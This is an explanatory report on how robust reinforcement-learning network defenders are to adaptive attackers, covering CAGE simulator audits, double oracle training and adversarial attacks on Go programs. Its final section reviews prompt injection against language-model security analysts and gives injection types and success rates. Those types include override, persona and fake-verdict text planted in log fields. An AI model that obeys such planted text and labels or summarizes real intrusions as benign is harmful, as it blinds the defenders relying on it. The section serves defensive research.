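No single test is conclusive. Defenders that trained against the same scripts may share a blind spot, so an attack that works on all of them isn't necessarily hard to stop. Retraining can fail because the training method is poor. If more than one explanation is true, the question is how much of the loss each accounts for.

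### Points and percentages

Trident's headline figure of 628% average degradation for CAGE 4 is a poor guide to how much damage the attackers did. The table shows the same results in points.

| Defender | Return against default attacker | Return against Trident | Points lost | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network | −202 | −2,084 | 1,881 | 930% |
| H-MARL Expert | −133 | −850 | 717 | 541% |
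| HMARL4 | −941 | −2,242 | 1,301 | 138% |
| Independent agents | −171 | −1,717 | 1,546 | 903% |

HMARL4 has by far the smallest percentage increase, yet it lost almost twice as many points as H-MARL Expert. Its percentage is small because it was already losing 941 points to the default attacker. A defender that does very well against the default attacker will show a very large percentage increase after even a moderate loss. Adding up the four defenders' losses before dividing gives an increase of 376% instead of 628%.

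The 99% degradation in CyberWheel is not comparable with these figures. Returns in CyberWheel are positive, so a fall to zero is a 100% degradation, whereas in CAGE 4 the percentage can rise into the thousands.

It also helps to know what happens without a defense. Rice and colleagues found that a CAGE 4 team that does nothing scores −6,593 against the default attacker. Even under Trident's attack, H-MARL Expert lost only about 13% as many points as that. Its defense had become much worse, but it had not stopped working. (An undefended network would probably lose even more to Trident than to the default attacker.)

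### A hand-written attacker

In November 2026, Rice and colleagues published an audit of CAGE 4 that included a new attacker, Wrecker. They wrote it by hand in the format of Trident's strategies, without a language model or any automated search. Wrecker can take the same actions as the default attacker but differs in two ways.

Wrecker does damage sooner than the default attacker. When it has scanned but not entered a machine in a subnet it has not yet searched, it tries an exploit 80% of the time, compared with 50% for the default attacker. Once it has user-level access there, it tries for root access 90% of the time, compared with the default attacker's 50%. With root access, 95% of its actions disrupt operations or degrade services, while the default attacker uses half of its actions to explore further.

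Wrecker also keeps returning to machines it controls. The default attacker picks its next machine at random, but Wrecker puts 64% of the weight on machines where it already has root access.

These changes lowered KEEP's return from −187 to −1,116 and H-MARL Expert's from −136 to −843, about six times the original loss in each case. Rice and colleagues also tested weaker versions of Wrecker against KEEP, and the results show where the damage came from.

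| Attacker | KEEP's return |
|---|---|
| Default | −187 |
| Wrecker's action probabilities, machines chosen at random | −317 |
| Same, with 4% of the weight on machines held at root | −325 |
| 16% | −539 |
| 32% | −773 |
| 48% | −928 |
| 64% (Wrecker) | −1,116 |

KEEP lost 129 points to the new action probabilities and another 799 to the preference for machines the attacker controlled. The loss grew steadily as that preference increased. This looks more like an attacker becoming more efficient than one finding a single trick, although a policy could also get steadily worse as conditions move further from those it trained in.

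Wrecker and Trident did about the same damage to H-MARL Expert (−843 and −850, respectively), but the Wrecker figure comes from 100 episodes and the Trident figure from three runs of 500 episodes each. Rice and colleagues also repeated their test six times with different random seeds for the defender, and the average was −883. It is therefore unclear which attacker is stronger, but an attacker that had never trained against H-MARL Expert did roughly as well as one that had.

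Trident may still have influenced Wrecker. Trident came out first, and its published example of a learned strategy already favored machines under the attacker's control. The comparison therefore shows that a simple, general strategy can do this much damage, but not that anyone would have thought of it without Trident.

### Dropped actions and the charge for Restores

The audit also found several quirks that affect CAGE 4 scores. A Restore takes five steps to complete, a Remove takes three, and an analysis or a decoy takes two. If a defender orders another action before the current one ends, the simulator discards the new order without reporting an error. If the discarded order was a Restore, the simulator still deducts a point.

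The observations described in the challenge's documentation do not show whether a defender is busy. KEEP and H-MARL Expert avoid the problem because their developers added code that reads this information elsewhere in the simulator and makes the defender wait. When Rice and colleagues switched that code off, KEEP's return against the default attacker fell from −187 to −287, and H-MARL Expert's fell from −136 to −282. In all 100 episodes, H-MARL Expert carried out exactly the same actions as it had with the code on, so its loss more than doubled without any change on the simulated network.

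The penalty for Restores explains almost none of the increase in losses against Wrecker. Against the default attacker, it makes up 41% of KEEP's loss and 27% of H-MARL Expert's, and accounts for 40 points of the 51-point gap between the two defenders. But KEEP ordered about 77 Restores per episode against the default attacker and 74 against Wrecker, while its total loss rose by 928 points. H-MARL Expert's Restores rose only from 37 to 41.

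The charge distorts percentages. With the charge included, KEEP's loss to Wrecker is 496% larger than its loss to the default attacker. Without it, the loss is about 850% larger, although the number of points lost is nearly the same (928 and 932).

The simulator discards attackers' orders in the same way, and an exploit takes four steps. The default attacker avoids this by waiting until its current action is over. If a learned attacker acted on every step, many of its orders would have no effect, which could make learning harder. This might help explain the weak results of Trident's PPO attacker in CAGE 4, if that attacker acted on every step. Rice and colleagues did not measure the effect on any attacker.

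### Random variation

Both defenders choose their actions at random, using the probabilities their policies assign. The official evaluation script fixes the random seed for the network but not for these choices, so the same defender gets a different score on each run. Rice and colleagues estimate that the random choices and their consequences account for 89% of the variation between KEEP's episodes against the default attacker, and 98% against Wrecker. Differences between the simulated networks account for the rest.

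An average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6 points against the default attacker and 32 points against Wrecker. Chance therefore can't explain a fall of 928 points, but it could easily explain the 7-point difference between Wrecker and Trident, or the 4.65 points between first and second place on the CAGE 4 leaderboard.

How the defender picks its actions matters much more. Against the same attacker, KEEP scores −187 when it draws its actions at random and −552 when it always takes the one with the highest probability. That drop is larger than the one GPT-4o caused as Trident's planner. A robustness test that used different settings with and without the attack could therefore report a large loss even if the attack had no effect.

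Results also vary between training runs. Rice and colleagues repaired some faults in KEEP's training code, then trained it from scratch with three random seeds. After the same number of updates, the three defenders scored −317, −219 and −190 against the default attacker. Masukawa and colleagues attacked a copy of KEEP that they had retrained themselves, so their result for the graph network comes from a single training run. The audit tested the three new defenders only against the default attacker, so it is unknown whether some are much easier to exploit than others.

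### Was a better defense possible?

For comparison, Rice and colleagues wrote a simple defender that reads the true state of the network from the simulator. It restores any compromised machine it is responsible for, at most once every 30 steps per machine. Against Wrecker it scored −275, far better than either learned defender. A more sophisticated policy with the same information might score higher, since this one evicts intruders only by restoring machines.

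They also gave the learned defenders a scripted supervisor, which reads the true state and orders a Restore when it finds a compromised machine. It waits at least 32 steps between orders to the same defender. One version sends each order immediately, and the simulator discards the order if the defender is busy. The other waits until the defender is free to send it.

| Defense against Wrecker | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
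|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | −1,116 | −843 |
| Supervisor sends orders at once | −663 | −744 |
| Supervisor waits until the defender is free | −491 | −428 |

Against Wrecker, adding a supervisor that waited gained KEEP 625 points and H-MARL Expert 415, closing almost three quarters of each one's gap to the defender with perfect information. Against the default attacker, the same supervisor gained them only 12.5 and 3.3 points. Wrecker therefore creates many situations in which a well-timed Restore would help but the learned policies do not select one.

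The first version of the supervisor shows how a quirk can produce a false conclusion. It helped KEEP far more than H-MARL Expert, and Rice and colleagues at first inferred that hierarchical defenders are harder to direct. The difference arose mainly because H-MARL Expert was busy more often, so only 36% of the supervisor's orders took effect, compared with 60% for KEEP. Most of the difference disappeared once the supervisor waited for defenders to be free.

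However, a real defender cannot read the true state. Rice and colleagues also tried a supervisor that relied on the defenders' own alerts and could send up to 77 orders per episode without waiting. It raised KEEP's return against Wrecker only from −1,116 to −1,081, which is within random variation. A supervisor with the same budget that read the true state raised it to −874. Much of the earlier supervisor's gain may therefore have come from information the defenders never had.

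The supervisor flagged a machine when an alert appeared and kept the flag until it ordered a Restore or saw the defender deal with the machine. These flags were a weak guide to which machines were compromised. Only 28% of flagged machines were compromised at any given step, compared with 20% of all the machines the defenders protected. The flags also missed about half of the compromised machines.

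A better policy could probably make better use of the same alerts. KEEP already does so to some extent. Against the default attacker, 46% of its Restores hit a compromised machine, although only 19% of the machines it could restore were compromised.

Two comparisons suggest that better defense was possible without perfect information. H-MARL Expert loses about 260 fewer points to Wrecker than KEEP does, averaged over six repeats, although neither can see the true state. By this measure, KEEP has a moderate blind spot. In the second comparison, a hand-written defender analyzes a machine after one alert and restores it after a second. With help from the supervisor that waits, it scored −373, better than either learned defender with the same help. Its score without the supervisor would be more informative, but the audit does not include it.

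### Retraining on Wrecker

If KEEP lost to Wrecker mainly because it had never encountered an attacker like it, further training against Wrecker should help a lot. Rice and colleagues gave KEEP that training in three separate runs, which improved its score by 72, 109 and 26 points, a small part of the 928 points it had lost against Wrecker. When they trained and tested KEEP against the version of Wrecker with half the preference for machines under its control, one run improved by 70 points and the other two got worse, by 52 and 124 points.

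This result is evidence against an easily repaired blind spot, but it doesn't show that KEEP was already close to the best possible defense. KEEP's training code has a fault that makes it discard 20 of every 25 episodes it generates, and the researchers kept the original learning rates. A different method might have found a better policy.

*Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) describes a related procedure for CAGE 2, in which attackers learn to beat the existing defenders and the defenders then retrain against them. The attackers also receive new actions, so the defenders' losses could come from those actions rather than from a blind spot.

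### What explains the CAGE 2 result?

CAGE 4's problem with discarded orders can't explain why Meijer's trained attacker succeeded in CAGE 2, because actions there take only one step. However, CAGE 2 has other bugs.

*CybORG++* describes three kinds of problem in the simulator. First, some of the defender's actions don't work correctly. The simulator treats one type of decoy as another, and the defender cannot remove a third type from a machine. Second, the reward is supposed to depend on how many machines the attacker has exploited, but only certain exploits reliably trigger the penalty. Third, the defender is much less likely to receive an alert about an exploit on some machines than on others.

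The missing alerts are the most serious problem for Meijer's result, because an attacker that learned to exploit them would make the defender appear to have a blind spot. The unreliable penalty could instead understate losses, because the defender's return may not fall as much as it should when an attacker compromises machines.

A blind spot is still a good explanation for part of the result, since the attacker's diversions seem to have drawn the defender away from more important servers. Meijer did not measure how much the diversions contributed.

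*CybORG++* includes a corrected version of CAGE 2, which would allow a direct test. If the attacker still won in that version, and did much less damage to a different defender, the case for a blind spot would be strong. The paper's faster version, MiniCAGE, is less suitable for retesting the same policies because it combines the decoy actions into one per machine, so both sides would probably have to train again.

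### What explains Trident's results?

The answer differs between defenders. For H-MARL Expert, the evidence suggests that the losses came from an attack that works against many defenders. Trident's untrained planner caused 65% of the extra loss, and Wrecker did about as much damage as the trained planner. KEEP also lost heavily to Wrecker, which shows that the same approach works against another defender. The two defenders might share a blind spot for attackers that keep returning to machines they control, but Trident did not need to find a weakness specific to H-MARL Expert to get this result.

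A blind spot is more plausible for the graph network. Its return fell by 1,881 points under Trident, about twice as much as KEEP's fell under Wrecker. Trident's untrained planner caused only 16% of that loss, so most of it depended on what the planner learned during training. The planner may have learned to exploit a weakness in this particular policy, or it may have learned better tuning that would work against any defender. The comparison with Wrecker is also inexact because the released version of KEEP and the retrained copy are different policies.

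The independent agents show a similar pattern, with the untrained planner causing only 17% of their loss, but nobody has published their results against Wrecker. HMARL4 was already weak against the default attacker, so the 1,301 points it lost under Trident could come from existing weaknesses or from a stronger attack.

In CyberWheel, an attacker that learns to avoid decoys would take points from any defender that relies on them. The conventional PPO attacker also did at least as well as Trident. This supports the explanation that the large losses came from a generally better attacker rather than from exploited blind spots.

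Masukawa and colleagues could separate these explanations further by running each of their four CAGE 4 planners against the other three defenders, which would add 12 pairings but no training. If each planner did far more damage to its own target than the other planners did, the attacks would be specific to those policies. If one planner did the most damage to all four defenders, it would simply be the strongest attacker. A similar control was informative in *The MAL Simulator*, where a hand-written defender also lost heavily to the learned attacker.

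### What a robustness report should disclose

Rice and colleagues examined five published sets of CAGE 4 results and found that none contained enough information to make its scores comparable with others. For example, the developers of HC-MARL, a hierarchical defender, list the score of their seven-member team next to the scores of five-member teams. The auditors ask researchers to disclose five things:

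- the exact version of the defender, and whether it is a released copy or a retrained one
- how it chose its actions, the random seeds, the number of episodes, and what the reported spread measures
- the scoring rule and the scenario
- the attacker
- whether counts of actions refer to orders or to actions the simulator carried out, and how many Restores the defender ordered

This list would make scores comparable, but a claim that an attacker exploited a blind spot needs more evidence. Researchers should run every trained attacker against every available defender and include at least one strong hand-written attacker. Without Wrecker, Trident's result for H-MARL Expert would look much more like the discovery of a hidden flaw. Researchers should also report how well two defenders do against the same attacker: one with perfect information, and the best one limited to ordinary alerts. The difference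 shows how much of the loss comes from missing information.

The report should state how much access and practice the attacker had. It should also give the result of every attacker training run, because an average hides the strongest attack, which matters most to an operator. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* recommends several independent training runs for defenders as well, so that readers can tell whether a weakness belongs to the method or to one policy.

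Researchers should report losses in points, alongside the score for doing nothing, with percentages only as a supplement. The same guidelines recommend measuring events on the network, such as which machines were attacked and how often. For an exploited defender, the most useful figures would be how long the attacker held important servers, how often it disrupted them, and how much downtime the defender's own Restores caused. McFadden and colleagues trace common flaws in this field to every stage from modeling the network to deploying the defender, so researchers should also publish their code and episode logs. Rice and colleagues recorded both what their supervisor ordered and what the simulator carried out, and without both records they would not have discovered that the simulator was discarding orders.

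## Does training against adaptive attackers remove the weakness?

Adversarial training means training a defender on an attack that beats it. This changes how the policy responds to what it observes, whereas the inversion defense tries to correct falsified readings. Adversarial training has a mixed record. Shah and colleagues repaired their alert-staffing policy this way, but KEEP recovered little when Rice and colleagues retrained it on Wrecker.

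Even when retraining the defender stops an attack, the attacker can train again. A fair test therefore freezes the retrained defender and trains a new attacker against it. Few studies of network defenders do this. The longest series of such tests comes from the game of Go.

### Retraining on the latest attack

The simplest procedure is to find an attack, train the defender until it withstands that attack, and stop. The two-by-two example from the first section shows how this can fail. Defender D1 loses 1 point to attack A1 and 10 to A2, while D2 loses 8 to A1 and 2 to A2. An operator who starts with D1 will discover A2, retrain on it, and end up with D2. The attacker then goes back to A1, and D2 loses 8. Retraining on A1 brings back D1, so the cycle continues indefinitely even though each round of retraining works against the attack it targeted.

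Keeping the old attack in the training data helps less than expected. If the defender trains on equal amounts of A1 and A2, D1 loses 5.5 on average and D2 loses 5, so training selects D2, which can still lose 8 in the worst case. The lowest average loss the operator can guarantee in this game is 5.2, which requires choosing between D1 and D2 at random with the right probabilities.

Shah and colleagues' repaired policy withstood new attackers, but it has only three inputs, so there were few places where another weakness could occur.

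### Training both sides together

In joint training, or co-training, the attacker and defender learn at the same time. The defender faces changing opponents, and nobody has to search for attacks by hand. But each side adapts to its current opponent. In the two-by-two example, the defender moves towards D2 when the attacker favors A2, and back towards D1 when the attacker returns to A1. They can keep cycling like this without either becoming harder to exploit.

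They can also settle into strategies that leave whole regions of the game unexplored. KataGo learned Go through self-play, a form of joint training in which a program plays against itself. It became far stronger than any human but still lost to the ring attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, suspect that self-play is the cause. A program has little reason to try odd positions against an opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning, so training never corrects its misjudgments of them.

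The evidence from network defense is thin. Galinkin and colleagues' defenders learned alongside their attackers and still lost most of their games. *AI vs. AI* (Miles, 2024), a poster about a British defense research program, describes a project that trained both attackers and defenders on networks generated by GPT-4. The project created 80 networks with an average of 24 computers each, and defenders that trained on more of them did better on networks they had never seen. This shows robustness to new networks but not to new attackers.

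### Keeping a population of strategies

Double oracle avoids the cycle by keeping every strategy it finds. An "oracle" here is any procedure that returns a best response. In each round, the method solves a small game limited to the strategies found so far, then uses each side's oracle to find a best response to the other side's solution. It stops when neither oracle can improve on its own side's current solution. The two-by-two example takes three rounds.

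| Round | Defenders | Attacks | Solution of the small game | Added next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D1 | A1 | D1 loses 1 | A2, which takes 10 from D1 |
| 2 | D1 | A1, A2 | The attacker plays A2 and D1 loses 10 | D2, which loses only 2 to A2 |
| 3 | D1, D2 | A1, A2 | D1 40% of the time, D2 60%; expected loss 5.2 | Nothing |

Round 3 reaches the 40/60 mixture from the first section, which has zero exploitability, so the method stops there.

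Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) apply the same loop to games in which a strategy is a whole policy. A simulator estimates the payoff for every pairing of attacker and defender, a solver finds the best mixture for each side, and reinforcement learning trains one new policy against each mixture. The finished defender is usually a set of policies with a probability assigned to each, and the operator draws one at random according to those probabilities.

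Double oracle can guarantee that no better attack exists only if the last check uses an exact oracle. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense* (2019) explains that double oracle converges when each side has a finite number of policies, but that there are far too many to search for the best one. Researchers therefore use reinforcement learning instead, and a training run that finds no better attack may have missed one.

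Suppose there is a hidden attack, H, that takes 3 points from D1 and 12 from D2. If the search misses H, double oracle stops at the same 40/60 mixture and computes an exploitability of zero. Yet against H the mixture loses

0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 12 = 8.4

If the search had found H, the solver would have chosen D1 about 59% of the time and guaranteed a loss of at most about 6.7. The mixture's true exploitability is therefore about 1.7. Testing D1 alone would not have revealed the problem either, because H harms D1 much less than A2 does.

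### Where the search falls short

An attack on a large network combines a type of action, an exploit and a set of target machines, which gives too many combinations to search exactly. In *CyGym*, a simulator built for game-theoretic analysis, Lanier and Vorobeychik (2025) approximate the search with a method called DOAR, which scores possible moves against one machine at a time, picks a promising move for each, and merges the picks into a joint action. They point out that DOAR can miss combinations. For example, two machines may each look barely worth attacking when attacking both would give the attacker a large advantage. Such an attack might never enter the population, in which case the defender would never train on it.

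Lanier and Vorobeychik (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games*, narrow the search further so that it can handle 10,000 machines. Their new method, MetaDOAR, learns to rank the machines and lets each side act only on the top few. In the reported settings that means one machine in a network of 10 and four in a network of 10,000. They prove a limit on what this can cost:

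loss in value ≤ Δ / (1 − γ)

Δ is the largest loss that ignoring the other machines can cause in a single decision, and γ is the discount factor, set to 0.99. The total loss can therefore be up to 100 times Δ. The proof also assumes exact values for every action the method considers. In practice nobody knows Δ, since measuring it would require finding the best actions that the ranking discarded. The formula explains how errors build up but does not guarantee how well any particular defender will perform.

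The result also depends on the learning method. PPO found a much weaker attack on H-MARL Expert than Trident did, so a double oracle run that relied on PPO could have stopped while that defender still looked fairly secure.

Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, address this by extending double oracle to several response oracles, so that different learning approaches can contribute to the same population. They also speed up each search with potential-based reward shaping. This gives the learner a bonus for progress, in the form

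γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is a score for how promising a state is. Over an episode the discounted bonuses cancel, except for one term at the start and one at the end. CyGym uses the same device for its attacker, with the fraction of compromised machines as Φ.

This kind of shaping might have kept Meijer's attacker out of the restore loop. The attacker would have lost the bonus whenever the defender restored the machine, so repeating the loop would have earned it nothing extra.

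### Results for network defenders

An early application of double oracle to security was choosing which alerts a team should investigate. In *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019) observed that attackers can exploit any fixed ranking of alerts by triggering only low-ranked ones. They assumed an attacker that sees every open alert and knows the defender's policy, including its probabilities, but not which alerts the defender will pick this time. They used reinforcement learning to compute approximate best responses for both sides.

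In tests on fraud detection and on alerts from Suricata, an open-source intrusion detection system, the resulting random policy beat the alternatives against this attacker. In nearly all cases, it still did so when some of the assumptions about the attacker were wrong. This is one of the better results for robustness, though the defender only chooses what to inspect and never has to evict an intruder.

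Miles reports results for defenders that do respond to intrusions. BAE Systems built a population with multiple response oracles and measured exploitability as the attacker's gain from switching to the best new attack that training could find. In CAGE 2, where the attacker learned with PPO, exploitability fell from 39.5 to −12.5. In another simulator, PrimAITE, where a genetic algorithm searched for attacks, it fell by 81%, from 0.0194 to 0.0036.

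In the CAGE 2 result, an exploitability of −12.5 means that the newly trained attacker did 12.5 points worse than the attackers already in the population. True exploitability can't be negative, because the attacker could always keep its current strategy and lose nothing, so the search missed the best response by at least 12.5 points. Miles describes the result as red being unable to win, but it shows only that the defense became harder for PPO to beat. A stronger search might still find an attacker that beats it.

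CyGym gives a more detailed comparison in a case study based on Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored campaign against US infrastructure. In the case study, 40% of the machines start out compromised. The table shows the defender's average payoff (higher is better) when the attacker also holds one zero-day, an exploit unknown to the defender.

| Attacker | Double oracle defender | Random defender | No defense | Fixed schedule |
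|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double oracle attacker | −32 | −73 | −108 | −1,500 |
| Random attacker | −24 | −62 | −68 | −1,471 |

The fixed schedule scans every seven days and resets everything every 30. The double oracle defender does best against both the trained attacker and the attacker that chooses its actions at random. But the random attacker is a weak test, and the trained attacker comes from the defender's own population, so beating it confirms that the loop roughly converged.

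The payoffs also need care, because a good one doesn't always mean that the defender contained the attacker. In the version without a zero-day, the trained attacker earned 1,328 points against the double oracle defender, slightly more than the 1,274 it earned against no defense at all. It earned only 840 against the fixed schedule, yet the schedule left the defender with by far the worst payoff, presumably because resets destroy so much useful work. (With a zero-day, the double oracle defender did limit the attacker, to 612 points compared with 954 against no defense.)

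The trained attacker also did poorly against opponents outside its population. In the version without a zero-day, it did worse against the fixed schedule than the random attacker, which earned 1,044 points. An attacker reused from another double oracle run may therefore be a weak test of a new defender.

In the 2026 follow-up, MetaDOAR earned higher payoffs than other methods at every network size. With 1,000 machines, it scored 0.14 per machine, compared with 0.07 for DOAR. However, the score averages the attacker's and defender's payoffs, so it can rise because the attacker is doing better. It measures how well the method finds profitable strategies for both sides, and is weak evidence of whether the defender became harder to exploit.

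### A fixed pool of attackers

The most recent work, *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, September 2026), reduces the number of simulations that PSRO needs. With 14 policies on each side, there are 196 pairings, and each needs several simulated episodes. The method simulates the pairings most likely to affect the solution and uses a learned model to predict the results of the rest.

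The first tests of the method used small artificial games whose true solutions a computer can calculate. In one game, after twelve rounds, the most that either side could gain by switching strategy was 2.4% of the payoff range with the method, which took 256 episodes, and 3.6% with simulation of every pairing, which took 784. That difference could be chance. In a harder game about dividing soldiers between battlefields, simulating every pairing was clearly better, at 4.5% against 8.2%.

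Nobody can calculate the true solution for CyGym, so Lanier and colleagues measured exploitability within a fixed pool of six attackers and six defenders. Low exploitability there means that none of the six attackers could do much better against the chosen mixture, but a seventh attacker trained after the mixture was final might. In CyberWheel, the pool was so uniform that every method that ran new simulations did equally well, which shows that a population of similar attackers reveals little about a defender, however carefully someone solves the game between them.

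Simulations that need less compute could still improve robustness if researchers use the saved compute to train the defender against more varied attackers. They should also reserve some compute for testing the defender against an attacker not used in its training, ideally one trained from scratch with a different learning method. For CyGym, that would mean freezing the defender's final mixture, training the new attacker against it, and reporting how far the defender's payoff falls.

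### Repairs to Go programs

Go researchers have run this kind of test repeatedly. After the ring attack became known, KataGo's developers began including training games that started from positions leading to the attack. These made up 0.08% of its training games in December 2022 and later a few tenths of a percent. The retrained program reliably beat the original attacker. Wang and colleagues then resumed training the attacker against the retrained program, and the attacker started winning again.

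Tseng and colleagues then tried two defenses of their own. The first was iterated adversarial training, which alternates between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. They ran nine rounds, with KataGo playing 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. For the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer to test whether the convolutional design caused the weakness. A convolutional network builds up a representation of the board from small patches, while a vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly.

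The table gives the results of new attackers against each repaired program. For comparison, the original attacker won 97% of games against the unrepaired KataGo at 4,096 positions per move.

| Repaired program | Positions searched per move | New attack | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | Ring | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Ring | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | Gift of two stones | 91% |
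| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | Larger ring | 56% |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 | Ring, last attacker in the series | 42% |
| After nine rounds | 512 | Ring, separately trained attacker | 81% |
| After nine rounds | 4,096 | Ring, separately trained attacker | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Ring | 78% |

All the repaired programs often lost to at least one new attacker. Most of the attacks varied the size of the ring or the arrangement of stones inside it. The exception was a trick in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. The transformer result suggests that the convolutional design did not cause the weakness.

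The nine-round experiment is the most informative for network defense because the defender still failed when forgetting was not the problem. With at least 16 positions of search per move, each new version of KataGo could usually beat all the earlier attackers, unlike the operator in the two-by-two example who swaps D1 for D2 and back. KataGo failed because it learned each variation of the ring separately, although the variations look alike to a human player and are about equally easy to defend against. A population that keeps every old attack would not fix this unless it also contained enough variety for the defender to learn a general defense. Tseng and colleagues suggest PSRO as a possible way to get that variety, but did not test it.

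Most of the network studies lack an outside attacker like this separately trained one. It started from an early version of the original attacker and never played against the intermediate defenders. Trained with less than 5% of the computing power used for the repaired program, it won 81% of games against that program at 512 positions per move.

The repairs did make attacks harder. The same attacker won only 4% of games once KataGo searched 4,096 positions, and more training did not help the attacker. Wang and colleagues also found that attackers needed more computing power for each gain in win rate against a repaired program than against an unrepaired one. They think that much more adversarial training could plausibly make exploiting KataGo require too much computing power to be practical. The May 2024 result is a reason to doubt that this will happen soon, since KataGo had by then trained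 on several generations of attacks and still lost more than half its games at a very high level of search.

A network defender starts from a weaker position than KataGo, which is superhuman at its task, sees the whole board, and faces an opponent with a limited set of legal moves. But KataGo's attackers could practice against an exact copy as often as they liked, and an operator can remove some of that advantage by keeping the defender's policy private. Until new attackers have tried and failed to beat a retrained network defender, it is safer to assume that retraining has made the next attack harder but not impossible.

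### The cost of robustness

A defender that prepares for the worst case usually performs less well in the ordinary case. In the two-by-two example, D1 loses 1 point to A1, while the 40/60 mixture loses 5.2. If most intruders use A1, an operator who chooses the mixture loses an extra 4.2 points in most attacks to protect against the few intruders who would use A2.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common adaptive attackers are. Let q be the probability that the attacker knows which defense it faces and responds with the best attack, and suppose all other attackers play A1. D1 loses 1 + 9q on average, while the mixture loses 5.2 whatever the attacker does. The mixture is better only if q exceeds about 47%. The threshold would move with less extreme numbers, but an operator who looks only at the worst case can easily choose a defense that loses more on average.

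The mixture also depends on the attacker not knowing which policy was drawn. If the operator draws one policy for a whole episode, the attacker may be able to tell from the first few responses whether it faces D1 or D2, and then choose the attack that works against that policy. Tong and colleagues' defender is less exposed to this because it makes a new random choice of alerts in each period.

Go should be an easy case because, as Tseng and colleagues note, the game doesn't force a player to trade ordinary strength for robustness. They still risked weakening KataGo's normal play by devoting 18% of its games to the attacker, a far larger share than KataGo's developers used. Part of the protection also came from searching more positions, which makes every move slower. A network defender that must respond within seconds could not gain much robustness that way.

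In network defense the trade-off is part of the task, because most responses disrupt somebody's work. Shah and colleagues' repaired policy resisted small provocations partly by letting a larger backlog build up before requesting help. In CyGym, Lanier and Vorobeychik found that the double oracle defender scanned less often when work was more valuable or defensive actions were penalized more heavily, and in extreme cases stopped defending altogether. That may be the best policy for the payoffs it was given, but an operator who wanted intruders out would have to set those payoffs differently. A study of a repaired defender should therefore report both its score against ordinary attackers and the downtime its responses cause, before and after the repair.

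Finally, searching for attacks can take a lot of computing power. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, it took 18 times as much as training KataGo to resist the attacks. The developer also has to do much of this work in advance. Miles expects military defenders to run in places where poor connections and safety rules limit updates, so an attack that the search missed could keep working long after someone discovers it.

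## Are language-model defenders open to similar attacks?

Security teams increasingly use language models to sort alerts, summarize incidents and recommend responses, and some let the models carry out the responses too. These models read logs as text, and attackers write some of that text. An attacker chooses the address and browser name in a web request, which the server usually logs, as well as the user name recorded after a failed login and the headers of an email.

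A language model receives its instructions and its data in the same stream of text, so it can mistake part of a log entry for an instruction. Planting text to cause this mistake is called prompt injection.

An attacker can inject text into a log just by sending a request to a public server, whereas flipping one of a defender's alert bits requires control of a sensor or its data. The logging system works as intended and delivers the text to the model. In this respect, injection resembles the misleading network moves that Molina-Markham and colleagues studied. But Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* that the attacker in that earlier work already had a foothold inside the network, while an attacker who injects text into logs can be an outsider.

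Blocking a malicious request does not necessarily remove its text from the log. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* (2026), a security vendor's summary, describes laboratory demonstrations in which text from blocked requests steered agents towards unauthorized actions. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) notes that a decoy accepting uploads also gives attackers a place to write whatever they like, knowing that a defender will probably read it.

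### Misleading a model that gives advice

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, as a security analyst. The model classified each log entry as benign, suspicious or malicious, summarized it, and recommended a response. It could not act on the network.

For each combination of task, injection and defense, the model read 200 synthetic log entries. Of these, 120 recorded attacks, such as attempts to slip commands into a database or log in with stolen passwords. The researchers added text to one attacker-controlled field in each of the 120. They tried four kinds of injection:

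- A direct override tells the model to disregard its instructions.
- A persona attack claims the authority of someone such as a security administrator.
- Context manipulation imitates the format of the model's input, so that the log seems to end and an official verdict seems to follow.
- An obfuscated instruction looks like encoded or machine-generated data.

The simplest defense labels each field and tells the model that the field's contents are untrusted. Of the other two, one adds a filter that removes suspicious phrases, and the other adds a restriction that limits the answer to a few fixed options. The table shows how often the two strongest injections succeeded. An injection succeeded if the model called an attack benign, omitted it from a summary or played it down, or recommended doing nothing.

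| Task | Injection | No defense | Labels | Labels and filter | Labels and fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Persona | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classification | Context | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary | Persona | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary | Context | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Response | Persona | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Response | Context | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

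Direct overrides never worked on classification and succeeded at most 15% of the time on the other tasks. Obfuscated instructions never worked, so they also serve as a control. Their failure suggests that the model rarely missed these attacks unless the added text misled it.

Summaries were the most vulnerable, probably because the model has to decide what to include and how to describe it. With no defense, context manipulation almost always spoiled the summary. The summary never explicitly labeled the attack benign, so a monitor that searched only for that label would have missed all of these failures.

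Pandey and Bhujang report that the injections' average success rate fell from 26.6% with no defense to 11.8% with fixed answers. The average understates the risk because it includes injections that almost never work, and an attacker would choose one that works. Against fixed answers, the best injection for each of the three tasks succeeded 33%, 38% and 20% of the time.

No defense was best for every task. With labels alone, the best attack on classification succeeded 17% of the time, but an attack on summaries succeeded 75% of the time. Also restricting the model to a fixed set of answers made persona attacks on classification more successful, by more than the margin of error of seven to nine points. The researchers suggest that the restriction comes too late, after the model has read the false claim of authority, and that having fewer possible answers leads the model to choose "benign" more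 often.

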